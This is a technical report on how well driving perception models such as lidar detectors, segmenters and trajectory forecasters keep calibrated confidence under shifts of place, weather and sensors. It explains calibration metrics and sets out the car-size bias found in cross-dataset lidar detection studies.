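# How well driving models know their own errors when the place, the weather or the sensors change

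## What does it mean for a driving model to be calibrated, and what is a shift?

Self-driving cars and many driver-assistance systems interpret the street using learned models, which are neural networks trained on recordings of earlier drives in which human annotators have marked the cars, pedestrians and road surface. Some of these models find objects, some sort the scene into road, pavement, building and so on, and some forecast where other road users will go in the next few seconds. Tracking and planning software then uses their outputs. All of the models make mistakes, so their outputs usually come with a confidence, a number that represents how likely the output is to be right.

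*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network can't confidently predict whether there is an obstacle ahead. This safeguard fails when the network is wrong but highly confident. Nothing in the output itself distinguishes such a confident error from a correct prediction made with the same confidence.

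Engineers train a network on data from certain streets, in certain weather, with certain sensors, but often have to run it in other conditions. The training data are called the source, and data from the new conditions are called the target. Test data are in-domain if they match the training conditions and shifted if they do not. A shift can make a model less accurate, sometimes without making it less confident. Many studies report only accuracy, so they cannot show whether confidence fell too.

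### Three kinds of model and the confidence each gives

An object detector takes a camera image or a sweep from a lidar (a sensor that times laser pulses to measure distance) and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as "car", a position, a size and a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence is about whether the car is there, and it usually doesn't indicate whether the box is off by ten centimetres or a metre. Some detectors also return a separate error range for the box. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that attaches a variance to each coordinate of the box's centre and to its length, width and height.

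A semantic segmentation network gives each pixel or lidar point a probability for every class, such as 0.97 for road and 0.02 for pavement, instead of producing a list of objects. The largest probability serves as the confidence.

Trajectory forecasters take the last few seconds of surrounding road users' movement, usually with a map, and predict several possible paths for each road user. Each path has a probability, and many forecasters also give a spread around the points along it. For these models, confidence means how the probability is divided among the paths and how wide the spread is.

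### Calibration and its error

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. The example that Guo and colleagues use is 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that this happens because once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training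 can still lower the loss by raising its confidence.

Nobody can check the definition at every value of $p$ with a finite test set, so evaluators group predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

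where $B_m$ is a bin, $n$ the number of predictions, and acc and conf the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Detectors need a small change. They return only the boxes that survived their internal filtering, and an outside evaluator cannot count all the places where the detector rightly reported nothing, so there is no accuracy to compute. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, put precision in its place, the share of returned boxes that are correct. The result is the detection calibration error (D-ECE):

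$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

*Cal-DETR* (2023), which presents a training method for better-calibrated detectors, gives both formulas, which differ only in that term. Segmentation can still use ordinary per-pixel accuracy, but *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) also applies the detector version to segmentation.

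An invented example shows D-ECE at work. On streets like those in its training data, a detector returns 100 boxes at confidence 0.9 and 100 at 0.6. Annotators find that 90 of the boxes at 0.9 are correct, and 60 of those at 0.6. Both gaps are zero, and so is D-ECE. In a new city the same detector again returns 100 boxes at 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, but now 70 and 50 are correct:

$$\text{D-ECE}=\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.70-0.90|+\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.50-0.60|=0.15.$$

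(Many papers multiply by 100 and would report 15.) The number of wrong boxes at 0.9 confidence has risen from 10 to 30, so a car that brakes for every box at that confidence brakes unnecessarily three times as often. The confidences are the same in both cities, so finding the error takes labelled data from the new city.

### What D-ECE leaves out

D-ECE is computed only over the boxes the detector returned. Suppose there were 160 real cars on the home streets and 240 in the new city, and the detector found 150 at home and 120 in the new city. It missed 10 cars at home and 120 in the new city, but D-ECE would still be 0.15 if it had missed none. Küppers and colleagues explain that an object the detector never found has no confidence score, so an outside evaluator has nothing to compare. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) attributes the same gap to counting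 only true and false positives, which leaves out the network's predictions of "background". A detector can therefore have a D-ECE of zero and miss half the pedestrians. Segmentation has less of this problem, because the pixels of a missed pedestrian still get some label, probably "road", with some confidence, and they count as errors.

D-ECE also depends on what counts as a correct box. Predicted boxes never match the true ones exactly, so evaluators usually set a threshold on intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area or volume they cover together. Suppose a car is four metres long and the predicted box is the right size but one metre too far forward. The boxes share three metres of the five they cover together, so IoU is 0.6. That box is correct under a threshold of 0.5 and wrong under 0.7. If the 30 boxes that became wrong in the invented city were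 all like this, the same outputs would be perfectly calibrated under the 0.5 threshold and off by 0.15 under the 0.7 threshold.

Driving studies use different rules for matching boxes. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars. Beemelmanns and colleagues follow the benchmark of nuScenes, a driving dataset with its own scoring, and match boxes whose centres are within 2 metres of each other. Under the centre rule, a box in the right place passes even if it is far too long or too short, so a D-ECE computed under one rule is not comparable with one computed under the other.

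Some researchers want the confidence to reflect how well the box fits too. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania define a localisation-aware error, LaECE, which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Beemelmanns and colleagues adapt it to distances, so that a box counts fully when its centre matches the true centre and not at all when it is 2 metres away. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues go further in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024) and want the confidence to equal the IoU itself. They give the example of two boxes with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With the IoU threshold at 0.5, D-ECE is lowest when the first gets confidence 1 and the second 0, which loses the information that the second box nearly fits. The IoU rule may not be usable for very small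 targets. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting people in infrared images from drones, replaces it for that reason, though it treats IoU as stable for cameras on vehicles.

D-ECE also depends on the confidence cut-off. Evaluators usually discard boxes below a confidence of 0.3 before computing it, but Kuzucu and colleagues found that changing the cut-off can reorder the detectors. Of five they compared on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the one that ranked worst at 0.3 ranked best at 0.7. Without a sensible cut-off, adding useless boxes can even lower the measured error. When Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel dummy boxes at confidence 0 to a detector's output, the localisation-aware error fell, because such boxes are always wrong and therefore perfectly calibrated. The filtering inside a detector also affects calibration. In the 2022 review, the post-processing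 of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, turned object probabilities that were too low into ones that were too high.

Averaging can also hide errors. If half the boxes at 0.8 lie near the middle of the image with a precision of 0.9, and half lie near the edge with a precision of 0.7, the bin's gap between confidence and precision is zero. Küppers and colleagues found a similar pattern in one COCO detector, whose calibration error grew towards the borders of the image, where, they point out, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears. They therefore also compute D-ECE in bins of position, width and height, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the resulting variants. Most of the driving literature reports only plain D-ECE.

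### Why average precision cannot show miscalibration

The standard accuracy score for detectors is average precision (AP). An evaluator sorts all boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and records at each step the precision and recall (the share of real objects found) so far. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

AP uses confidence only to sort detections, so halving or squaring every confidence leaves AP unchanged. In the invented new city, replacing the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.7 and 0.5 would lower D-ECE from 0.15 to zero without changing AP. Kuzucu and colleagues showed the same effect with Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector that had an AP of 44.1 and a D-ECE of 12.8 on COCO. They fitted isotonic regression, a step function that maps old confidences to new ones without reversing their order, on held-out COCO images. AP stayed at 44.1 and D-ECE dropped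 to 1.3.

Two detectors with the same AP can likewise differ in calibration. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), RetinaNet and FCOS have equal AP on medium-sized objects, but FCOS is better calibrated. So a reported drop in AP in another city shows that the detector finds fewer objects, draws more wrong boxes, or places boxes less accurately. Finding out whether its confidences fell too takes a separate measurement, which many of these papers don't include.

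### Error ranges and forecasts

Where a model gives a range instead of a yes-or-no score, calibration becomes a question of coverage. If a detector states an error range for the position of each car, then its 90% ranges should contain the true position 90% of the time, its 50% ranges half the time, and so on. The miscalibration area adds up the failures over all levels:

$$\text{MCA}=\int_0^1 \bigl|\hat{\pi}(p)-p\bigr|\,dp,$$

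where $\hat{\pi}(p)$ is the share of true values that fall inside the model's central range of level $p$. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is as bad as it gets.

If a detector states a standard deviation of half a metre when its position errors really have one of a metre, its 95% ranges contain the true position about 67% of the time, and its miscalibration area is roughly 0.20. Beemelmanns and colleagues compute this measure only over correctly matched boxes, so it isn't affected by missed cars or by detections of cars that aren't there. Missed cars don't affect D-ECE either.

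Negative log-likelihood (NLL) works for classes and ranges alike. It is the average, over test cases, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ the true outcome and $\hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability the model assigned to it. When the true class had probability 0.9 the cost is about 0.1, when it had 0.1 the cost is 2.3, and when it had 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident errors dominate the total. For a position with a normal error range the cost per case is, up to a constant,

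$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

with $\mu$ the predicted position and $\sigma$ the stated standard deviation. Missing by 2 metres costs 7.3 if the stated deviation was half a metre and 1.2 if it was 2 metres. That makes NLL a natural score for a trajectory forecaster, whose probabilities and spreads together say how likely it held the path that the other car then drove.

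A model can reach the best possible average negative log-likelihood (NLL) only by giving the true probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) prefer NLL for this reason in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Its drawback is that it combines accuracy and calibration in one number. In one training run followed by Guo and colleagues, test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while NLL got worse.

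### Losing accuracy without losing calibration, and the reverse

A detector might return 100 boxes at 0.9 confidence on a clear day, with 90 correct, and 100 boxes at 0.5 in fog, with 50 correct. Its accuracy is much lower in fog, but it is still calibrated, and the planning software can use the lower confidence to slow the car down. If a software update raised every 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the boxes, accuracy would stay the same, but the confidences would no longer match how often the boxes are correct.

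Oksuz and colleagues measured the second kind of difference in a driving setting, in a case where calibration improved. They trained Faster R-CNN on street images from nuImages, tested it on 45,000 images from BDD100K, another driving dataset, and applied a simple linear correction to its confidences. The localisation-aware calibration error fell from 26.5 to 9.8, while their accuracy error, which combines false boxes, missed objects and poorly fitting boxes, stayed at 73.5.

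A detector can be well calibrated even if its confidences are useless for sorting good boxes from bad. If the invented detector had given all 200 of its home boxes the same confidence, 0.75, and 150 had been correct, its D-ECE would be zero. Some benchmarks, including Shifts, therefore also score how well a model's uncertainty ranks its errors.

### Temperature scaling, ensembles and dropout

Engineers can correct confidences after training with a small function fitted on held-out labelled data, which goes by the name of post-hoc recalibration. Temperature scaling is the simplest version. It divides the network's raw class scores $z_k$ by one number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

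$$\hat{p}_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.87 at $T=1$ and 0.67 at $T=2$. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, this cut the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

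With labelled data from the invented new city, a temperature of about 2.6 would turn the 0.9 into 0.7 and the 0.6 into 0.54, and D-ECE would drop from 0.15 to about 0.02. But the method assumes that later data resemble the data used for the fit, so a temperature fitted at home may be wrong elsewhere.

A deep ensemble is several copies of a network, each trained on the same data from a different random starting point. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend using five copies and averaging their probabilities. When the copies disagree, the averaged probabilities are more evenly spread, so the ensemble's confidence is lower. For a predicted position, the ensemble's variance is the average of the copies' variances plus the variance between their predicted positions.

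Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread out of one network. Dropout switches off random units during training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on in use, running the same input through the network several times and treating the variation between runs as the uncertainty. This avoids training five networks, but the repeated runs take time that a moving car may not have, and Beemelmanns and colleagues describe such sampling methods as often inefficient. Unlike a temperature, ensembles and dropout don't have to be fitted on labelled data from the new conditions. They are used in the hope that the disagreement will grow by itself when the input is unfamiliar.

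### Place, weather and sensors

A shift of place means another city or country, with different road layouts, vehicles and driving habits. A shift of weather or light means rain, fog, snow or darkness, which alter the sensor signal and sometimes how people drive. A sensor shift means a different lidar or camera, or the same one mounted elsewhere on the car. Engineers also use "calibration" for fitting a sensor's position and angle to the vehicle. In this report, that is called sensor alignment, and "calibration" always concerns a model's confidence.

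Researchers usually test a model under shift by training it on one public dataset and testing it on another, which nearly always changes several things at once. Wang and colleagues trained lidar detectors on KITTI and tested them on Waymo, among other pairs. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe, in clear daytime weather, with one 64-beam lidar. Waymo was recorded in three places in Arizona and California, partly at night and in rain, with five lidars. Annotators labelled 8 object types in KITTI and 4 in Waymo. Any of these differences could contribute to a drop in accuracy between the two datasets, and separating their effects requires further experiments.

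The table lists the datasets that matter most for what follows. The first five entries come from Wang and colleagues and describe the 2020 versions. Shifts, from the Russian company Yandex, is a collection for testing forecasters, and Cityscapes is a standard dataset for segmentation.

| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | One 64-beam lidar, stereo camera | Clear, day |
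| nuScenes | Boston; Singapore | One 32-beam lidar, six cameras | Varied with rain, day and night |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | Five lidars, five cameras | Varied with rain, day and night |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | Two stacked 32-beam lidars, stereo pair and seven cameras | Varied without rain, day and night |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | Roof lidar with 40 or 64 beams, two bumper lidars, seven cameras | Clear, day |
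| Shifts | Moscow and other cities in Russia, Israel and the United States | Recorded tracks of road users and maps, no raw sensor data | Dry, rain and snow |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly in Germany | Stereo camera | Fair weather, day |

Some designs come closer to changing one thing at a time. The nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore were made with the same kind of sensor set, so training a model on one city and testing it on the other changes the place but not the type of equipment. However, traffic in Singapore also keeps to the left, and the climate is different. Another approach is to alter the recordings. Oksuz and colleagues applied one of 15 artificial corruptions, such as fog, blur or noise, to each driving image at three levels of severity. This degrades the image while keeping the street and camera the same. The method is less realistic, though, because artificial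 fog does not make other drivers slow down.

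## Why do lidar detectors get the size of cars wrong in another country?

A lidar detector trained on German streets tends to draw boxes the size of German cars around American cars. Wang and colleagues found this in 2020, when they trained detectors separately on KITTI, Argoverse, nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo and tested each one on all five datasets. They used PointRCNN, which works on the individual lidar points, and PIXOR, which sorts the points into a grid seen from above. They converted the other four datasets to KITTI's format, kept only objects in view of the front camera and within 70 metres, and scored only cars, at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

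The study measured AP, not calibration, so its results can't show whether the detectors' confidence fell abroad. The table gives PointRCNN's 3D-box AP for the easy cases, which are unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
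| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

The KITTI detector scored 11.9 on Waymo, against 85.3 for a detector trained on Waymo itself. The Waymo detector did just as badly on KITTI. Scores could fall much less between datasets from the United States. The Waymo detector scored 74.5 on Lyft, against 87.3 for a detector trained on Lyft. Every detector did poorly on nuScenes, including the one trained on it, probably because the 32-beam lidar used for nuScenes returns few points per car. The nuScenes detector scored as well on Lyft as it did on nuScenes, and Wang and colleagues infer that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

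PIXOR also lost accuracy when it was tested on a different dataset. On a bird's-eye-view score, which ignores height, it reached 28.3 when trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, and 9.8 when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it reached 87.2 on both. Wang and colleagues then resampled the input so that every scene had the same number of points, and the 9.8 rose to 28.6, so point density explains some of the loss but not most of it.

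### Right cars, wrong boxes

A detector can fail on a car under the 0.7 threshold by returning no box or by returning one that fits badly. To find out which was happening, Wang and colleagues tested detectors on KITTI and lowered the threshold step by step. The AP of the detectors trained in other countries rose at once and levelled off below a threshold of about 0.4, where they did about as well as the detector trained on KITTI. They had been finding the cars and ranking them above clutter about as well as the local detector did, but their boxes fit badly.

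Wang and colleagues then tested box size directly. When a predicted box overlapped a true car with an IoU above 0.2, they gave it the car's true length, width and height but kept its predicted centre and rotation. The KITTI-trained detector's AP on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, and the Waymo-trained detector's AP on KITTI rose from 13.1 to 78.2. Size errors therefore account for most of the drop in AP between these two datasets.

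Car size accounts for less of the gap between other pairs of datasets. With true sizes, the detector trained on Lyft went from 39.4 to 58.4 on KITTI and the one trained on Argoverse went from 33.9 to 59.2, still far below the 82.5 of the detector trained on KITTI itself. Some of the remaining gap must come from boxes that are misplaced, wrongly turned or drawn where there is no car. Wang and colleagues call size the primary hurdle, and the evidence for that is strongest for the pair with the largest size difference.

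### The far side of the car

A lidar measures only the surfaces its pulses reach. From a car straight ahead, it gets points on the rear and perhaps a strip of one side. The box still has to enclose the whole car, so the network estimates the rest from the cars it was trained on. Wang and colleagues found that the boxes a Waymo-trained detector drew on KITTI stayed close in size to the cars in the Waymo data, although KITTI's German cars were smaller.

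Detectors can also misplace the far end of a car without any change of country. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) examined the errors of a modified PIXOR on cars straight ahead of the sensor and facing towards or away from it. The errors in a car's position along the road and in its length had a correlation of 0.62. In the paper's two examples, the detector placed the near end of the car well and the far end badly, which also shifts the centre of the box.

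The effect of national car sizes on IoU is easy to compute. Wang and colleagues collected four years of sales data and found that the average car sold in Germany was 1.49 m high, 1.79 m wide and 4.40 m long. The average car sold in the United States was 1.75 m high, 1.93 m wide and 5.15 m long. Suppose a detector puts a box of the German size on a car of the American size and places it perfectly. The smaller box lies entirely inside the larger, so the overlap is the German volume and the union is the American one:

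$$\text{IoU}=\frac{1.49\times 1.79\times 4.40}{1.75\times 1.93\times 5.15}=\frac{11.7}{17.4}\approx 0.67.$$

The box counts as an error at an IoU threshold of 0.7 and as correct at 0.5. This is true whether the box shares its centre or its rear end with the car, as long as it stays inside the car's true box.

Seen from above, the same box has an IoU of 0.79 and passes the 0.7 threshold. This helps to explain why the KITTI detector's AP on Waymo was 45.2 from above but only 11.9 in 3D. Wang and colleagues suspected that height is hard to get right, but a box can fail in 3D without a large error in any one dimension. The example box is 15% too small in height, 7% in width and 15% in length, and multiplying the three ratios gives a 3D IoU below 0.7.

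The cars in the datasets differ in size more than the sales averages do. The average KITTI car is 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high, while the average Waymo car is 4.80 m long, 2.11 m wide and 1.79 m high. A KITTI-sized box placed perfectly on a Waymo-sized car has an IoU of 0.53 in 3D and 0.62 from above, so it fails the 0.7 threshold in both cases.

The hidden side of a car does not fully explain the size errors. If it did, length should be the worst dimension for cars ahead, and width should be fairly accurate because the lidar can see the rear. *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) scored each dimension separately, requiring an overlap of 0.85 in that dimension alone. When a detector called PV-RCNN was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, its AP in the easy cases was 89.0 for height, 73.9 for length and only 12.1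 for width. The same design trained on KITTI reached 92.8 for width.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors overfit most on the end of the car that usually faces the sensor. They point out that cars in Waymo's data are 30% wider than those in KITTI's but only 23% longer. They also suggest that the many points on the visible end make it easier for the network to predict a width from what it learned in training. If so, the detector predicts the width of an American car even though it has the evidence for the correct width.

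The test is stricter on width than on length. A box on an average KITTI car can be up to 69 cm too long, but only 29 cm too wide, and still reach an overlap of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues report that the absolute errors in length and width are similar. The result also depends on the pair of datasets. When PV-RCNN was trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, two datasets whose cars are nearly the same size, it did better on width than on length or height.

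Newer designs didn't remove the problem in this study. TransFusion-L, which uses a transformer and no preset box sizes, reached a 3D AP of 35.3 on KITTI when trained on Waymo, compared with 82.6 when trained on KITTI.

### Correcting the size

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest, which they call output transformation, adds the difference between the two datasets' average car sizes to every predicted box. When a detector trained on KITTI is run on Waymo, each box grows by 91 cm in length, 49 cm in width and 26 cm in height.

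Statistical normalization changes the training data instead. Wang and colleagues took the difference in average car size between the target and the source and added it to the dimensions of every labelled car in the source scenes. They scaled the lidar points inside each box to match, put them back into the scene, and continued training the detector on the altered scenes. The method needs no labelled scenes from the target, only the average length, width and height of its cars.

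The third remedy, few-shot fine-tuning, continues training on ten labelled scenes from the target. The results below are for PointRCNN in the easy cases, with 3D AP first and bird's-eye-view AP second.

| Remedy | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 / 45.2 | 13.1 / 51.9 |
| Size difference added to the output | 16.2 / 86.1 | 3.9 / 64.0 |
| Training cars resized, using dataset averages | 53.3 / 84.6 | 48.7 / 82.1 |
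| Training cars resized, using sales averages | 22.8 / 66.7 | not reported |
| Ten labelled target scenes | 70.9 / 87.4 | 67.0 / 81.0 |
| Detector trained on the target | 85.3 / 90.1 | 82.5 / 88.0 |

Adding the full difference in average car size to a detector's output over-corrects because the detector already partly adjusts for car size. A larger car reflects pulses from a wider and higher area, and Wang and colleagues found that the predicted sizes moved slightly from the source average towards the target average. If a KITTI detector predicts a height of 1.70 m for a Waymo car that is 1.79 m high, adding the 26 cm difference gives 1.96 m and increases the error from 9 cm to 17 cm.

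The two scores in each cell suggest that this happened mainly in the vertical direction. From KITTI to Waymo, the transformed boxes scored 86.1 from above, close to the 90.1 of a local detector, but only 16.2 in 3D. Their outline on the ground was mostly right, so the remaining error must be in their height or vertical position. From Waymo to KITTI, the correction made the 3D score worse. This fits the height result of Zhang and colleagues, although that result comes from another detector. If the height is already correct on KITTI, taking off 26 cm leaves a box 1.27 m tall on a car 1.53 m tall. Such a box passes the 0.7 IoU threshold only if its outline from above has an IoU of at least 0.84.

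Resizing the training cars avoids the problem because the network learns the larger boxes together with the points that larger cars return. Resizing helped much less when the training and test datasets were both American, and it sometimes made detection worse. For example, the Argoverse detector's AP on nuScenes fell from 21.8 to 18.6.

The average car sizes also have to come from the right source. With national sales figures, which are available without recording any data, the result on Waymo was 22.8 instead of 53.3. The difference in average width is about 15 cm in the sales figures but 49 cm between KITTI and Waymo. Waymo's average car is 18 cm wider than the average car sold in the United States, probably in part because Waymo's annotators labelled vehicles of all kinds as cars. Another possible reason for the mismatch is that KITTI dates from 2011 and the sales data from later years.

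Car size in these experiments depends partly on which vehicles each dataset labels as cars. Wang and colleagues note that Argoverse labels the Ford F-Series, a pickup, as a car, whereas nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. If a Waymo detector reports a truck as a car, the detection is correct under Waymo's labelling rules but false under KITTI's, whatever its confidence.

Ten labelled scenes gave the highest 3D score for both directions in the table, perhaps because they reflect the sensor and the labelling rules as well as the size of the cars. With 20 labelled KITTI scenes, detectors first trained on Lyft or Waymo matched a detector trained from scratch on 500.

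Later work made the correction in the anchors, the default boxes of fixed size that many detectors adjust to each object. Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, trained a detector called SECOND on Waymo and changed only the anchor size when running it on KITTI. Its AP for cars rose from 16.4 to 66.8 without retraining. They chose the anchor size by its AP on labelled KITTI data, so 66.8 is a best case. From Waymo to nuScenes, the same change raised AP only from 18.7 to 21.3.

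Eskandar and colleagues conclude that the detectors have learned something general about cars but apply it at the wrong scale. This reading is complicated by the fact that the best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when the target cars were larger on average. Leaving out anchors didn't help, since the anchor-free CenterPoint reached only 13.9 on KITTI.

Eskandar and colleagues also tested resizing the training cars at random, which requires no information about the target. This raised SECOND's AP on KITTI from 16.4 to 41.9, but lowered it on Waymo from 57.4 to 49.0 and on nuScenes from 18.7 to 14.1. Training on many sizes seems to weaken what the detector learns about the usual car size, which is useful information wherever the cars match the training data.

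Size errors also occur when detectors are trained on simulated data and tested on real recordings. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) describes a detector for lidars mounted beside the road. Among 2,494 boxes that had a confidence of at least 0.3 and matched a real car, the typical car was 94.5% as long and 90.5% as wide as predicted. The correction also rescales the output, but its factor comes from comparing predicted boxes with true ones. It therefore measures the detector's error directly but needs labelled target scenes, unlike the dataset averages of 2020. Enlarging the boxes of pedestrians by 12% raised their AP from 0.130 to 0.149.

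In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), which studied the same kind of task, training detectors on cars of realistic size raised car AP by 0.05 to 0.09 on four test sets. Labels were a problem here too, because half of the objects labelled as vans in one test set had car-sized boxes.

Detectors can also fail abroad for reasons other than car size. A CenterPoint trained on Argoverse 2 did poorly on nuScenes, which *AutoExpert* (2025) attributes to the difference between the lidars. *MUSDA* (2026), which adapts detectors that use both lidar and cameras, tests a move from nuScenes to Waymo, two datasets whose average cars differ by only a few percent in length and height. The unadapted detector had a car AP of 25.8, and shifting the coordinates and dropping the strength of the lidar reflections from the input raised it to 44.0. These scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5 for cars instead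 of Waymo's usual 0.7, because adapted detectors tend to produce boxes that fit less well. That threshold is reasonable for comparing adaptation methods, but it hides many of the size errors found in 2020.

### What a wrong size does to the confidence

A detector's confidence can stay high when its size estimate is wrong because the two usually come from different outputs. In Feng and colleagues' version of PIXOR, one output gives the probability that an object is present, and others give its position, orientation, length and width. Training raises that probability wherever there is a car. An American pickup returns many points that look like a vehicle, so the probability can reach 0.9 even when the predicted box ends 75 cm short of the bumper.

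Some detectors, such as a version of SECOND that Zhang and colleagues tested, also predict the IoU of each box, which might lower the confidence of boxes that fit badly. But the network learns to predict IoU from cars in the source data, whose hidden sides it estimates well, so it may well predict too high an IoU for its boxes abroad. Zhang and colleagues report only AP for this detector, which was 25.6 when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, about the same as PV-RCNN's 25.1.

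Size errors make D-ECE depend heavily on the matching threshold. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes at confidence 0.9 in a new country. Ninety of them are on real cars, but 60 of those have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7 because their size is wrong. D-ECE is zero at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 only 30 boxes count as correct and D-ECE is 0.60. The localisation-aware error of Oksuz and colleagues would be about 0.30 if the 90 boxes had an average IoU of 0.67.

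The confidences correctly reflected that a car was there, so the predicted size needs correcting, or at least its stated error range. Recalibrating all these confidences down to 0.3 would reduce D-ECE from 0.60 to zero at the 0.7 threshold, but the planning software would then treat cars that are almost certainly there as doubtful.

The effect of the size error depends on the manoeuvre. When a vehicle follows a long American car, the missing 75 cm is at the far end and doesn't affect the braking distance. The error matters more when the vehicle overtakes and pulls back in, or when the far end of a crossing car sticks out beyond its box. *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* (2024) proposes scoring detectors on the surfaces nearest to the vehicle for a similar reason. These scores are less sensitive to size differences between datasets. The paper also adds EdgeHead, a component that trains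 detectors to fit those surfaces more closely.

A size bias can badly miscalibrate a detector that predicts its own error range. Suppose it predicts the length of each car with a standard deviation of 20 cm, which is accurate at home, and all the cars abroad are 75 cm longer than predicted. Its 95% range extends only 39 cm to either side, so it never contains the true length. Even much wider ranges miss, so the miscalibration area for length is almost 0.5, the worst possible value. To avoid this, the detector would have to widen its ranges on unfamiliar cars, which ordinary training on home data does not train it to do.

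Feng and colleagues are among the few who have measured stated box uncertainty across countries. They trained their PIXOR detector on KITTI and computed a calibration error for seven outputs: the object score, two numbers for orientation, two for position, and the length and width. For the box outputs, this error works much like the miscalibration area. On KITTI, the error averaged 0.159 over the seven outputs. Even there, in the country where the detector was trained, the error was highest for car width, at 0.286, compared with 0.109 for the object score.

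Without recalibration, the average rose to 0.218 on nuScenes. Feng and colleagues report only the average for that dataset, and it includes the object score. nuScenes also has different weather and a lidar with half as many beams, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from the size of the cars.

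## What happens when the lidar or the cameras differ from those used in training?

Wang and colleagues' Waymo-trained detector had a 3D AP for easy cars of 85.3 on Waymo but only 21.6 on nuScenes. Cars in the two datasets are almost the same size, so the box-size bias cannot explain much of this drop. A detector trained on nuScenes reached only 38.1 there, which suggests that the nuScenes lidar makes cars harder for any detector to find, and that training on a different lidar lowers accuracy further.

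### How many points land on a car

A spinning lidar fires pulses along a fixed set of vertical angles, called beams, while it turns. The number of points on a car depends on how many beams cross it and how many pulses each beam fires on the way across. For a flat surface of height $H$ and width $W$ at distance $d$, the count is roughly

$$N\approx\frac{H/d}{\delta}\times\frac{W/d}{2\pi/P},$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between neighbouring beams in radians and $P$ the number of points per beam in one turn. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the points.

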